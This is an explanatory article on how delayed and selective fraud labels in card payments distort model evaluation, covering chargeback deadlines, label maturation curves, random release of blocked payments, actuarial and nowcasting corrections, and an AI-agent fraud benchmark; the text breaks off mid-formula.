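# Delayed fraud labels and the auditing of automated decisions

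## Why does it take weeks to learn whether a payment was fraud?

Card fraud is the unauthorized use of a payment card or its details. Banks and payment companies look for it with automated systems that score each payment's risk and act on the score within a fraction of a second. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) cites a European Central Bank figure of 1.8 billion euros in losses for 2018 on cards from the Single Euro Payments Area alone.

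Most of these systems use a machine-learning model, a program that learns which combinations of amount, place, device and habit tend to go with fraud. It learns from past payments that someone has marked as fraudulent or genuine, and that mark is the payment's label. The people who run the system also need labels to tell how often it is right. But a label usually doesn't arrive until someone checks the payment, such as a cardholder who reads a statement or an investigator who gets to the case. The time between a decision and the arrival of its label is the label delay, which research papers also call label latency or verification latency.

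Some fraud labels are wrong because cardholders overlook small fraudulent charges or dispute purchases they made themselves. Fraud teams still use labels as their ground truth, meaning the outcome they treat as correct when they judge a decision, so their ground truth is always approximate.

The same problem arises wherever software acts quickly and the results appear late. AI agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools without a person approving each step, are a recent example. An agent can make a mistake in a customer's record in seconds, and people may not find it until the end of the quarter. Payment fraud is an older example, and payment companies have measured the delay.

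### One payment, from the score to the ruling

Suppose a thief buys headphones for 180 euros from an online shop on 1 March with somebody else's card details. The payment also involves the issuer (the bank that gave the cardholder the card), the acquirer (the bank or processor that handles the shop's card payments) and the card network that connects the two.

Mastercard's *Chargebacks Made Simple Guide* (2023) describes how a purchase is first approved or refused. The acquirer sends the purchase to the network, which checks the card's security features and forwards the request to the issuer. The issuer approves or refuses it, and the answer returns by the same route while the thief is still on the checkout page. The acquirer then submits the purchase record so that the issuer can bill its customer. This step, called clearing, usually follows within a day.

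A model scores the payment somewhere along this route. The real-time check that Nguyen and colleagues describe has to finish within a hundred milliseconds. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer model at the payments company Ant International that takes 47 milliseconds on average. The whole path, including fetching the user's payment history, is allowed 250 milliseconds. When the model scores the payment, the system has the details of the purchase and the card's past, but no information about what happens afterwards.

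It can mistake a genuine payment for fraud (a false positive) or let a fraudulent one through as genuine (a false negative). A stricter threshold stops more fraud but also blocks more genuine payments. Real-time checks tend to let payments through. Nguyen and colleagues report that these checks favour precision (the share of flagged payments that are fraud) over recall (the share of all fraud that gets flagged), which leaves a large part of the fraud to be caught later. Ant International intervenes on only 0.5% of its traffic because every intervention gets in the way of legitimate users. The headphones purchase therefore has a good chance of going through.

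If a system refuses a payment, the cardholder has no charge to dispute, and no later event shows whether the refusal was right. Statisticians call labels selective when the decision itself determines whether anyone can see the outcome.

After the approval, a second, slower model scores the purchase again, using more of the card's history. If the score is high, the system sends an alert to a human investigator, who checks the transaction and blocks the card if it was fraud. This verdict, called investigator feedback, is the quickest label a fraud team gets from a person. It still takes from a few minutes to several days, according to Nguyen and colleagues, because the number of investigators is limited and they take the riskiest alerts first. A fraudulent payment with a moderate score can wait in the queue for days, and one that never triggers an alert gets no investigator feedback.

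Sometimes the cardholder has to discover the fraud, and may report it weeks after the payment. The issuer learns of the fraud from that report, but the shop and its acquirer still don't know about it, so a fraud model running on their side has no fraud label for the payment yet.

The issuer can now report the fraud to the network and open a chargeback, which reverses the payment after the cardholder or the issuer disputes it. The networks treat these as separate duties. Visa (2024) covers fraud reporting and dispute resolution in different chapters of its rules, and Mastercard's *Chargeback Guide* (2023) allows an acquirer to contest a fraud chargeback if the issuer never reported the fraud to Mastercard's Fraud and Loss Database. One fraudulent purchase can therefore produce two labels on two dates, and a payment company may receive either one first.

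Only the issuer can start a chargeback. For Mastercard payments, an informal round comes first, according to ServiceNow's *Chargeback in Mastercard transaction disputes* (2026). Mastercard alerts the merchant and invites it to offer a refund or voucher, or to provide evidence that the customer did make the purchase. If the merchant does not respond, the formal procedure begins. The shop then receives a notification of chargeback, according to Adyen's *Mastercard chargebacks*, which describes the process from the processor's side. If the fraud model belongs to the shop or its processor, this notification may be the first label the model gets for the headphones purchase.

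The formal procedure has several rounds. In the first chargeback, the issuer returns the transaction with its reasons, and Mastercard credits the issuer and debits the acquirer. The acquirer, acting for the shop, can accept the loss or send the transaction back with supporting documents, which is called a second presentment. The issuer can then give in or escalate the dispute to arbitration, after a further exchange called pre-arbitration where the rules require it. Mastercard's staff decide the arbitration case, and the losing side can appeal.

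The ruling on a chargeback does not always settle whether the payment was fraud. Mastercard describes the chargeback as a way to determine the *financial liability* for a disputed transaction, and an acquirer can win without disproving fraud. The guide's list of defences includes a PIN transaction and a card with two or more earlier fraud chargebacks, but a thief may have made the purchase in either case. Some chargebacks do not allege fraud at all, as Mastercard has separate categories for authorization failures, processing errors and complaints about goods. Elavon's *Mastercard transactions Chargeback reason codes* lists 41% of the processor's Mastercard chargebacks in 2024 under the code for payments that the cardholder did not authorise. A fraud team that treated every chargeback as a fraud label would also be counting disputes over problems such as late deliveries.

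Nobody calls the bank to say that a charge was genuine, so a payment counts as genuine only after enough time has passed without a complaint. The length of the wait depends on how long people have to complain, and the card networks set limits on that.

### How long the networks allow

The usual time limit for disputing a card payment is 120 calendar days. Mastercard's rules for cardholder disputes apply it to complaints including counterfeit goods, cancelled subscriptions, hotel no-show charges and purchases that failed to complete. The start date depends on the type of complaint. For counterfeit goods, it is the Central Site Business Date, a processing date in Mastercard's own system. For a subscription, it is the settlement date, and for a timeshare, it is the date the customer cancelled. The limit for domestic payments in mainland China is 90 days.

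For fraud chargebacks, where the cardholder did not authorize the payment, Chase's *Chargeback Timeframes and Reason Codes* (2021) gives a limit of 120 days from the transaction date, and Elavon gives the same. For the headphones bought on 1 March, that window closed on 29 June. A cardholder who discovers the payment on a statement in July is too late for this kind of chargeback, even though the payment was fraudulent.

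The 120 days can start well after the payment. When a shop delivers counterfeit goods late, Mastercard counts from the day the customer received them, and when goods never arrive, Chase counts from the expected delivery date. The payment processor Adyen says that in some Visa and Mastercard cases, such as a pre-order or a trip, the cardholder has up to 540 days from the transaction. This is consistent with the 120-day limit if 540 days is the maximum when the count starts late. Chargeflow's *Stop BFCM chargebacks before they ship*, a guide by a company that sells chargeback services, says the 540 days are not a general extension for fraud, so 120 days is the better guide for stolen-card fraud. The 540-day figure deserves some caution because both statements come from companies that deal with disputes, not from a network's rulebook.

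These limits also change. Chase records that Mastercard's window for duplicate processing and similar errors fell from 120 days to 90 in 2019. The Mastercard limits above for cardholder disputes come from the August 2023 edition. Redo's *The Mastercard chargeback reason codes a Shopify store actually sees* describes a 19 May 2026 edition that drops an older code for charges the cardholder does not recognise and puts those complaints under the code for missing authorization. A company that compares fraud labels across several years may be comparing labels collected under different rules.

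The deadline for opening a chargeback is only the first of several. The table shows the time limits, in calendar days, that Adyen lists for several networks. Each total is the sum of the other columns and assumes that every party uses all its time.

| Network | Bank opens chargeback (from payment) | Merchant replies (from notice) | Final decision (from merchant's defence) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
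| Visa, collaboration route | 120 | 18 | 60 | 198 |
| Visa, allocation route | 120 | 18 | 45 | 183 |
| Mastercard | 120 | 40 | 70 | 230 |
| American Express | 120 | 14 | 50 | 184 |
| Discover | 120 | 25 | 80 | 225 |
| China UnionPay | 180 | 30 | 20 | 230 |

Since July 2025, merchants have had only 9 days to respond to Visa disputes over payments processed locally in the United States or Canada. Processors also set merchants' deadlines a few days before their own. Chase, for example, must respond to the network by day 45 and asks for the merchant's material by day 39.

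A dispute that goes through every stage can take longer than the table suggests. If the issuer disputes the headphones purchase on the last day, 29 June, and the acquirer uses its full 45 days, the second presentment arrives on 13 August. Mastercard then gives the acquirer 30 days to answer a pre-arbitration case and 10 to answer an arbitration case. Using both periods in full brings the case to 22 September. The loser has 45 days after the ruling to appeal, which extends the case to 6 November, 250 days after the purchase. This total excludes the time the issuer takes between rounds and the time Mastercard takes to rule. Few 180-euro purchases can be worth disputing for that long.

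### How long it takes in practice

Most cardholders complain well before the deadline. Two sets of figures on measured delays are useful, though they seem at first to disagree badly.

Nguyen and colleagues used data from a working fraud detection system at a large payment company to measure how long the company took to block a card after its first fraudulent payment. It blocked 1% of the affected cards within an hour, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. They note that most academic studies of fraud detection use a week to ten days as their verification delay.

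They also timed the next payments on the same card, which can be done without human judgement. More than 90% of the accounts had at least one further transaction within a day of the first fraud. About 78% had two, 70% had three and 66% had four. The curves start with a jump because many frauds are followed almost at once by more payments on the same card. Fraud experts likewise told the researchers that a thief with a working card uses it quickly and often.

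We can estimate from these two curves how much the bank could have known while it waited. After a day, 70% of the compromised cards were still unblocked, and 70% had at least three new transactions. The curves do not show how far these two groups overlap, so the share of cards that were still open and had at least three later payments on record was between 40% (70 + 70 − 100, if the groups overlap as little as possible) and 70% (if they coincide).

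Those payments provide some evidence about the earlier one. A first purchase abroad looks suspicious on its own, but much less so if the next three come from the same town, as they would on a holiday. A rapid series of purchases makes fraud more likely. Nguyen and colleagues trained a neural network that uses a card's payments before and after the one in question. On more than 30 million transactions, it detected fraud better than a comparable network that didn't use the later payments. But a later payment does not establish whether the earlier one was fraud. It is a proxy signal, a quantity available before the label and used to estimate what the label will be or how well the system is performing.

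Labels arrived much more slowly in the second set of figures. Han and colleagues measured when fraud labels arrived for Ant International's payments from April and May 2026. Their broader measure counts a payment as fraud if a bank reported it or if it led to a fraud chargeback. The narrower one counts only the chargebacks. Each percentage below is a share of the labels that had arrived by 26 October.

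| Payments from | Label | By day 30 | By day 60 | By day 90 | By day 120 | 99% reached on day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Bank report or chargeback | 67.2% | 85.3% | 93.5% | 97.9% | 148 |
| April | Chargeback only | 65.4% | 85.3% | 94.3% | 99.4% | 119 |
| May | Bank report or chargeback | 64.1% | 86.1% | 94.3% | 98.7% | 124 |
| May | Chargeback only | 63.0% | 85.3% | 94.5% | 99.4% | 117 |

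About a third of the fraud labels were still missing a month after the payment, and about a seventh were still missing after two months. A maturation curve shows this delay by giving the share of a group's eventual fraud labels that has arrived at each age. The group, here the payments made in one month, is called a cohort. A cohort is mature once it is old enough that nearly all its labels have arrived.

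More than 99% of the chargebacks had arrived by day 120, almost exactly as the dispute rules would lead one to expect. In the broader measure, 2.1% of April's labels arrived after day 120. These must be largely bank reports, to which the chargeback deadline need not apply. Bank reports add surprisingly little early on, even though one might expect a bank to report fraud long before it finishes preparing a dispute. By day 30, the broader measure is ahead of chargebacks alone by less than two percentage points in April and by about one in May.

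The table probably makes labels seem to arrive somewhat sooner than they do, because it leaves out any label that had not arrived by 26 October. By then, the last payments of May were only 148 days old, while those from the start of April were 208 days old, so late labels for May had less time to arrive. This may be part of the reason why May seems to reach 99% on day 124 and April only on day 148. The curve of Nguyen and colleagues has a related gap, since it leaves out compromised cards that nobody ever identified, which have no blocking date.

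The same fraud can have a delay of a week by one study's measure and three months by the other's, because the two studies time different events. Nguyen and colleagues measure once per card, from the first fraud until the card is blocked. Han and colleagues measure from each payment until a bank report or a chargeback is on record. If the cardholder's bank notices the headphones purchase on 4 March and blocks the card, the first delay is three days. The bank may still take until May to file the chargeback, and the second delay lasts until then. The systems also differ in age, in customers and probably in who reports fraud to them, so some of the gap may reflect real differences in speed, but the published figures are not enough to tell how much.

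How long a fraud model waits for its labels depends on where they come from. A bank that issues cards and employs investigators learns a good deal within ten days. A payment company that relies on bank reports and chargebacks needs about three months to see 94% of its fraud. Academic experiments usually assume a delay of about a week, which suits the bank but is far too short for the payment company, so their results may not apply to companies of the second kind.

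### What can change during the wait

The system keeps making decisions before the labels for earlier ones arrive. The blind period is the most recent stretch of decisions, for which too few labels have arrived to measure performance. Its length depends on what share of the labels a team needs. By Ant International's figures, getting 90% of them takes between 60 and 90 days. A team can measure a month's performance sooner, but incomplete labels make it look better than it was. Even a careful measurement describes past performance, and its evidence age is the time since the system made the decisions behind the available labels.

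Old evidence does harm mainly because payments change. They change in two ways, and labels matter far more for the second. Covariate drift is a change in the kinds of cases that arrive. For example, a shop starts selling abroad, and foreign cards go from 5% to 30% of its payments. Concept drift is a change in the relation between a case's visible features and its true outcome. For example, night-time purchases of 50-euro gift cards may be harmless for years, until a gang starts using them to empty stolen cards. The purchases look the same as before, but more of them are now fraudulent.

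Let *x* be the features of a payment and *y* its true outcome, fraud or genuine. Covariate drift is a change in P(*x*), the distribution of the features. Concept drift is a change in P(*y* | *x*), the probability of fraud given the features. The team can track P(*x*) the same day, because it has each payment's features on arrival. To estimate P(*y* | *x*), it also needs *y*, which arrives late. The gift-card gang could work for weeks before the first chargebacks form a pattern, and if the model's scores do not change, its operators have no obvious reason to investigate.

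In a random audit, investigators check decisions chosen by chance, each with a known probability of selection. Ordinary alerts show investigators only payments that the model flagged as suspicious, but a random audit also includes payments that it did not flag. The audit does not remove the delay, because an investigator who examines a fraudulent purchase on the day it happens may find nothing wrong with it, and the cardholder who could report it has not yet seen the bill.

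## Which decisions never get a reliable label?

Even after the 120-day chargeback window closes, a fraud team has no outcome for the payments it refused and has recorded the wrong outcome for some of those it approved. Both gaps are permanent, so they affect mature cohorts as well as recent ones.

### Approved payments with the wrong label

If a team counts a payment as genuine when no chargeback arrives by the deadline, it mislabels every fraud that nobody disputed, such as a 6-euro charge the cardholder overlooked.

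*Doing good by fighting fraud* (2021) reports a test of Daredevil, a check for mobile apps that asks customers to verify their payment method. Over three months, an app flagged 12,474 transactions as suspicious and put them through the check, which passed 7,612 and blocked 4,862. Twelve of the passed transactions led to chargebacks, which the paper reports as a false negative rate of 0.16%. It also notes that actual fraud may be higher because some victims may not have reported it to their bank.

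The 0.16% is the share of passed transactions that led to a chargeback. A false negative rate normally means the share of all fraud that a check missed, which can't be calculated here because nobody knows how many of the 4,862 blocked transactions were fraudulent. If 1,000 were, Daredevil missed about 1% of the fraud, but if only 12 were, it missed half.

Even when a cardholder reports a fraud, there may be no chargeback. The issuer may refund a small charge from its own funds because the staff time for a dispute would cost more. A merchant may offer a refund in the informal round that precedes a Mastercard chargeback. Banks can also fail to report a fraud to the network. Mastercard lets acquirers contest a chargeback on that ground, so this probably happens, though the rule doesn't show how often.

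Other labels wrongly mark a customer's own purchase as fraud. Some customers dispute purchases they made themselves, because they have forgotten them or want to keep the goods and get the money back. Payment companies often call this friendly fraud, and the resulting chargeback can look the same as one for a stolen card.

Suppose a month's approved payments include 1,000 frauds. Cardholders and banks report 850 of them, and customers falsely dispute 100 genuine purchases. The team counts 950 frauds, which is close to the true total, but it has missed 150 frauds and included 100 genuine purchases, and the count will still be 950 a year later. These errors are hard to measure because the team would need evidence of fraud that does not depend on anyone filing a dispute.

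### Refused payments

Nobody can dispute a refused payment, so it never gets a reliable fraud label. This is a case of the selective labels problem, which also arises in bail decisions. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) explains that a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues faced the same obstacle in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) when they compared judges with an algorithm that predicts crime. If the algorithm recommends releasing someone whom the judge jailed, no outcome shows which was right. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) notes that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that people want to improve.

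*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the problem as *Y* = *Z* × *Y\**. For payments, let *Y\** be 1 if the payment would turn out to be fraud and 0 otherwise, and let *Z* be 1 if the system approves it and 0 if it refuses. The recorded label *Y* is 1 only for an approved fraud. It is 0 for an approved genuine payment, a refused genuine payment and a refused fraud, so a database that stores "no chargeback" as 0 does not distinguish between these three cases.

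Statisticians can estimate the missing outcomes from the recorded ones if two assumptions hold. One is that outcomes are missing at random, which means refused payments are no more likely to be fraud than approved payments with the same recorded features. The other is overlap, which means every kind of payment has some chance of approval.

Judges probably violate the missing-at-random assumption, since they see things in the courtroom that never enter the data. The assumption is more plausible for an automated fraud system, which decides from stored features, but a fixed threshold violates overlap completely. If a system refuses every payment with a score above 50, it has no approved payments in that range to learn from. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes the same difficulty with human experts, where the cases they find easiest to reject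 never appear in the labelled data.

Lakkaraju and colleagues get around the problem with a method called contraction, which uses differences in leniency between judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a stricter judge, with similar cases, releases 80. Researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, have the algorithm pick the 10 riskiest to detain, and compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the stricter judge released. They know the outcome for everyone in both groups. A payment company with one model and one threshold has no such differences in leniency, but it can create them by approving some payments that its model would refuse.

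### How one model's decisions train the next

Companies retrain their fraud models regularly, and the old model's decisions determine which outcomes the new one can learn from. In the earlier example of the gang that buys 50-euro gift cards at night with stolen cards, the old model blocks most such purchases and approves a few from long-standing customers. The new model trains only on approved payments. Nearly all the night-time gift-card purchases among them are genuine, so the new model may give such purchases low fraud scores. The gang's purchases would then go through until enough chargebacks arrive for another round of training.

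The team could instead keep the blocked payments in the training data and label them as fraud, but the new model would then also learn the old one's mistakes. If the old model wrongly blocked travellers' payments for train tickets abroad, the new model would train on those payments as examples of fraud, and no later outcome would correct the labels.

*Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) simulated a similar loop in fraud screening of bank account applications, where the cases the system classifies as fraud are never verified. The researchers trained and evaluated models over four rounds, moving the data forward by a month each time. False positive rates differed only slightly between groups of applicants at the start, and the paper reports that unfairness between the groups increased. Its account of fraud labels is otherwise rather optimistic, because it assumes that the true label eventually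 becomes known for every case the system does not classify as fraud.

Manapat, who then managed a product group at the payments company Stripe, described the same feedback loop in a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*. In his example, a team trains a model on nine months of payments and tests it on October's. The team leaves out the latest 60 days because disputes take time to arrive. The model does well, and the company starts using it to block payments. A year later, the team repeats the procedure with the same features and algorithm, and the results are much worse.

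The new data come from a period when the first model was already blocking payments, so much of the fraud it recognized is missing from both training and testing. Manapat agrees with the common suspicion that fraudsters adapt, but says this does not explain such a large drop. He gives no figures for the drop, and the years in his example are illustrative.

### Releasing a few blocked payments

Stripe addressed this by approving a small, random share of the payments it would have blocked and observing what happened to them. Analysts then weight each of these payments by one divided by its probability of approval, a method called inverse-probability weighting. If that probability is 1%, each payment has a weight of 100, because it represents itself and about 99 similar payments that stayed blocked.

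Suppose a company's model would block 10,000 payments a month, and the company releases 1% of them, or 100, at random. Four months later, 70 of the released payments have turned out to be fraud and 30 genuine. Scaling up by 100, an estimated 7,000 of the 10,000 payments were fraud and 3,000 were genuine payments that the company should have accepted. In general, the estimated number of frauds is the sum of *yᵢ*/*pᵢ* over the released payments, where *yᵢ* is 1 for a fraud and 0 otherwise, and *pᵢ* is the probability of release. The estimate is correct on average because each fraud in this example has a 1-in-100 chance of adding 100 to the sum, so it adds 1 on average.

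Any single month's estimate can differ noticeably from the true number. If the company would have blocked *N* frauds and releases each with probability *p*, the variance of the estimate is *N*(1 − *p*)/*p*. For 7,000 frauds and a 1% release rate, the variance is 693,000 and the standard deviation is about 830, so roughly 95% of months would produce an estimate between 5,400 and 8,600. Because the company knows the total number of payments, it can narrow this range to about 6,100 to 7,900 by applying the 70% fraud share in the sample to all 10,000 payments.

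Releasing more payments narrows the range further but lets more fraud through. The table assumes that 70% of the payments are fraudulent and that each fraud costs 180 euros, the price of the headphones in the earlier example.

| Share released | Payments released | Frauds let through | Fraud loss per month | 95% range for the fraud share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 70 | €12,600 | 61% to 79% |
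| 4% | 400 | 280 | €50,400 | 66% to 74% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 700 | €126,000 | 67% to 73% |

Halving the width of the range means allowing about four times as much fraud. Questions about a small group of payments are even harder to answer. If 200 of the 10,000 payments are for gift cards, a 1% release gives the team about two of them to judge by.

Analysts can use the same weights to estimate recall. Manapat gives an example with a million payments. The model scores 900,000 of them below 50 and approves them, and 10,000 of these turn out to be fraud. The model would block the other 100,000, but the company releases 5% of them, or 5,000, and 4,000 of those are fraud. Weighting each released payment by 20 gives an estimated 80,000 frauds among the 100,000. The model therefore catches about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%.

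Stripe released a larger share of these payments near the threshold and very few with the highest scores, because a payment that scores 51 is a close call, while one that scores 100 is almost certainly fraud. For every payment, it recorded the score, the release probability, what the model would have done and what the system did. Analysts can use this record to test a threshold that the company has never used. They can also train the next model on the weighted payments, which puts the missing kinds of fraud back into its data.

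Some of Stripe's estimates were unstable because it released some payments far less often than others. If the company releases only one in 10,000 payments with a score of 100, each released payment has a weight of 10,000. Stripe tracked precision and recall over the previous 90 days, and both jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the window. The calculation also assumes that payments are independent, although a thief may try the same card ten times in a row. Manapat's solution is to release or block the whole checkout session.

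A released payment can still get the wrong label. In the 1% example, suppose the victims of 7 of the 70 released frauds never complain. The team then counts 63 frauds and 37 genuine payments. Because each released payment has a weight of 100, the team estimates that it wrongly refused 3,700 customers, 700 more than the true figure of 3,000.

*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) treats random release as a simple form of exploration, in which a system accepts some losses to learn more. The paper suggests more selective methods, such as Thompson sampling, which chooses each option about as often as it seems likely to be the best.

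Other researchers have tried to avoid the fraud loss by estimating the missing outcomes. In *Virtual Control Group*, written at Meta, Tocker (2022) objects that a control group lets bad activity into the system, and that manual review is laborious and gives very noisy labels. He proposes a statistical estimate instead, and reports that in several cases it predicted the amount of fraud among blocked transactions with acceptable error.

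*SR-Fraud* (2026) uses payments from one risk level as stand-ins for blocked payments at the next. In a replay of past data, a system using these stand-ins caught 12.3 percentage points more of the fraud than a fixed model did, compared with 15.0 points more when it had the true labels. The paper cautions that the stand-ins do not show whether any individual blocked payment was fraud.

Lenders have long had a similar problem with rejected loan applicants. They can't observe whether these applicants would have repaid, so they try to infer it from the repayment of accepted applicants. According to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), Crook and Banasik tested the assumption behind this method in 2004 and found that it holds only under narrow conditions. A payment company that relies on such estimates still needs a few real outcomes to check them against, which it gets by releasing some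 of the payments it would otherwise block.

### When past decisions serve as labels

An experiment with AI agents shows how badly a system can do when it treats past decisions as the truth. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) simulates a food delivery company in New York with 81 million orders and several kinds of fraud. AI agents search the company's records and take actions such as banning accounts. The researchers know who committed fraud in the simulation, so they can score each action against the truth, including fraud that the simulated company never detected.

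In one task, the agent reviews 308 couriers and deactivates those who steal orders. The company's automated fraud detector first warned these couriers in the second half of the year but never deactivated them. The prompt describes the scheme and says that how the detector treated couriers it warned in the first half shows how to tell thieves from unlucky couriers.

OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra took its labels from that history, counting a first-half courier as a thief if the engine had deactivated the courier or staff had confirmed a theft. It then trained several classifiers, which reached an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.932 on later cases held back for testing. This means they scored a randomly chosen courier labelled a thief above a randomly chosen courier labelled honest about 93% of the time, compared with 50% for chance.

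The labels were reliable only for the couriers whom the engine had deactivated. The engine had warned 659 couriers in the first half and deactivated 203 of them, of whom 199 were thieves. But 254 of the 456 it did not deactivate were thieves too. Many of them counted as honest in Astra's data, so a classifier improved its AUC by giving them low scores. Astra had in effect learned to look for couriers the engine would catch, but the 308 under review were, by construction, couriers the engine had not caught. Astra deactivated one courier, who was not a target, and found none of the 78 thieves it was meant to find. Astra's filed note did describe the labels as proxies and not as independent proof of intent.

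With a shorter prompt, Astra compared delivery evidence with the buildings the orders were going to. It deactivated 65 couriers, including 40 of the 78 targets and no innocent ones. The other 25 were what the researchers call neutral, meaning accounts that are bad but not what the task asks for. Across 47 combinations of model and reasoning effort, the shorter prompt raised the average score from 8.8 to 32.0 out of 100.

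The longer prompt had recommended the engine's history, while the shorter one left out that advice and the description of the scheme and its economics. Tomitsuka and colleagues therefore conclude that the comparison shows how wording steers a model. They say it does not show that Astra would choose poor labels unprompted, or that classifiers are worse than rules. They also ran each combination only once per prompt, in a simulated company. Even with these limits, the 0.932 measured agreement with the company's past decisions.

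A random check of 20 of the 456 couriers whom the engine had left alone could have exposed the problem before anyone trained a classifier. About 11 of the 20 would have been thieves. Even if the delivery evidence had identified only half of them, as it did with the 78 targets, the check would have found five or six thieves in a group labeled largely honest.

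## How do incomplete labels distort recent results?

Many of the frauds that a system lets through eventually get the right label, but until then the database shows them as genuine payments. On 31 March, the headphones purchase of 1 March has no chargeback, just as it would if the cardholder had bought the headphones herself. Statisticians call such a case right-censored, which means that observation ended before the event of interest, which may never happen.

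Right-censoring makes the latest months appear to have less fraud than they did. A team can avoid the problem by waiting for more reports to arrive. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) describes observation windows of 120 days or more as common in payment systems, so the results would be at least four months old. To get an answer sooner, the team has to estimate how many frauds are still to be reported.

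### Dividing by the maturation curve

Let *F*(*a*) be the share of fraud labels that have arrived by an age of *a* days, according to the maturation curve. It starts near 0 and rises towards 1. If cardholders and banks have reported *r*(*a*) frauds by that age, the estimated total is *r*(*a*)/*F*(*a*).

Suppose a system misses 2,000 frauds in a normal month, and 40% of them are reported within 30 days of the payments (*F*(30) = 0.40). This is slower than at Ant International, where about two thirds of the labels had arrived by then. After 30 days, the team has 800 reports. Then a gang finds a weakness, and missed fraud doubles to 4,000 a month. After another 30 days, the team has 1,600 reports for the bad month, so it seems to have 20% less missed fraud than an older month with a nearly complete count of 2,000. The team can see the doubling if it compares both months at the same age (1,600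 against 800), or if it divides 1,600 by 0.40 to get 4,000.

The estimate must use each payment's own age. On 30 April, the payments made in April are between 0 and 30 days old, so the share of frauds reported is well below 40% for most of them. A team making an estimate that day should treat each day's payments as a separate cohort and divide the frauds reported in each cohort by the value of *F* at that cohort's age.

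Incomplete labels also inflate measured recall. Suppose the system also catches 3,000 frauds a month, which investigators confirm within days. Recall is 60% in a normal month (3,000 of 5,000) and 43% in the bad one (3,000 of 7,000). But 30 days after the bad month's payments, the team knows of only 4,600 frauds and calculates a recall of 65%, so the system seems to have improved when it has become much worse.

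Incomplete labels distort recent recall because caught and missed frauds get their labels at different speeds. If every fraud waited equally long, the counts of caught and missed frauds would shrink in proportion and recall would stay about right. In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, Prati and de Faria (2026) simulated streams in which positive cases waited much longer for their labels than negative ones, whether or not the model had caught them. In one run, recall on the labels that had arrived was 0.859, while true recall was 0.711. They attribute the gap to early labels over-representing the class that is confirmed first. Yet over 200 runs on another simulated stream with similar delays, the average error was only −0.003, so much of the gap in the single run may be due to chance. A fraud team can't count on errors averaging out, because its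 investigators label the caught frauds first.

### How insurers and epidemiologists correct for late reports

Insurers have the same problem when they close their books for the year, because people whose homes flooded in December may not claim until spring. The insurer must set money aside for these unreported claims. A standard tool is the chain-ladder method, which starts from a table of claims by period and age. The table below shows invented figures for missed frauds instead, as a team would see them on 31 May.

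| Payments from | By day 30 | By day 60 | By day 90 | By day 120 | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 800 | 1,400 | 1,800 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| February | 880 | 1,540 | 1,980 | | 2,200 |
| March | 760 | 1,330 | | | 1,900 |
| April | 1,600 | | | | 4,000 |

In the three older months, the count grew by a factor of 1.75 between day 30 and day 60. It then grew by about 1.29 up to day 90 in January and February, and by about 1.11 from there to day 120 in January. The product of these factors is 2.5, so the estimate for April is 1,600 reports times 2.5, or 4,000 frauds. Multiplying by 2.5 is the same as dividing by 0.40, so the chain ladder is a way to estimate the maturation curve, and it can use February and March before they are mature. It assumes that a new cohort will grow by the same factors as the older ones.

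The newest estimate tends to be unstable because it comes from multiplying a few early reports by a large number. Actuaries often steady it with the Bornhuetter–Ferguson method, which adds the reports so far to the share of an expected total *E* that is still to be reported: *r*(*a*) + (1 − *F*(*a*)) × *E*. If the fraud team expects 2,000 frauds a month, its April estimate is 1,600 + 0.60 × 2,000, or 2,800. This estimate is steadier but shows only 800 of the 2,000 extra frauds, because the method assumes that the expected total is about right, and a sudden attack makes it too low.

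Health agencies count infections by the day symptoms began, but the reports arrive later. This biases the latest counts downward, as Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*. The delay ranges from several days for influenza to months for tuberculosis and years for AIDS, according to *Nowcast-It*, a paper on software for adjusting such counts. Epidemiologists call estimating the current totals "nowcasting".

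The model's basic quantity is *p*(*t*, *d*), the probability that a case that began on day *t* reaches the agency *d* days later. Adding up *p*(*t*, *d*) for all delays up to *a* gives a maturation curve for day *t*. Each day can have its own curve, so the model can allow for slower reporting at weekends or in an overloaded health service. The modeller also has to choose a maximum delay, and *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* stresses that it must be long enough to cover almost all cases. For chargebacks, the 120-day deadline is a natural choice, but some bank reports arrive later.

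*Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing* (McGough, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) adds the assumption that each day's total is related to the totals before it, because people catch infections from earlier cases. This helps steady the model's estimates for the latest days. The assumption probably suits fraud less well. A gang that buys a batch of stolen card numbers can start using them overnight, and a model that assumes gradual change would at first treat part of the jump in fraud as noise.

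### Chapelle's model for individual cases

The methods so far estimate totals for a cohort. Online advertisers needed to predict whether a single click will lead to a purchase (a "conversion"), which may come up to a month later. Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, proposed a model that jointly estimates whether a conversion will happen and how long it will take.

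When the model is applied to fraud, a fraud report replaces the conversion. Let *p* be the probability that a payment with features *x* will ever be reported as fraud. The model estimates *p* by logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. In the model, the delay before a reported payment's report follows an exponential distribution with rate *λ*, so the average delay is 1/*λ*. Both *p* and *λ* depend on the features.

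A payment whose report arrived after *d* days contributes this term to the likelihood, the probability of the observed data under the model:

*p* × *λe*^(−*λd*)

This is the probability that a report ever comes, times the density of its coming after exactly *d* days. A payment with no report at age *a* contributes:

1 − *p* + *p* × *e*^(−*λa*)

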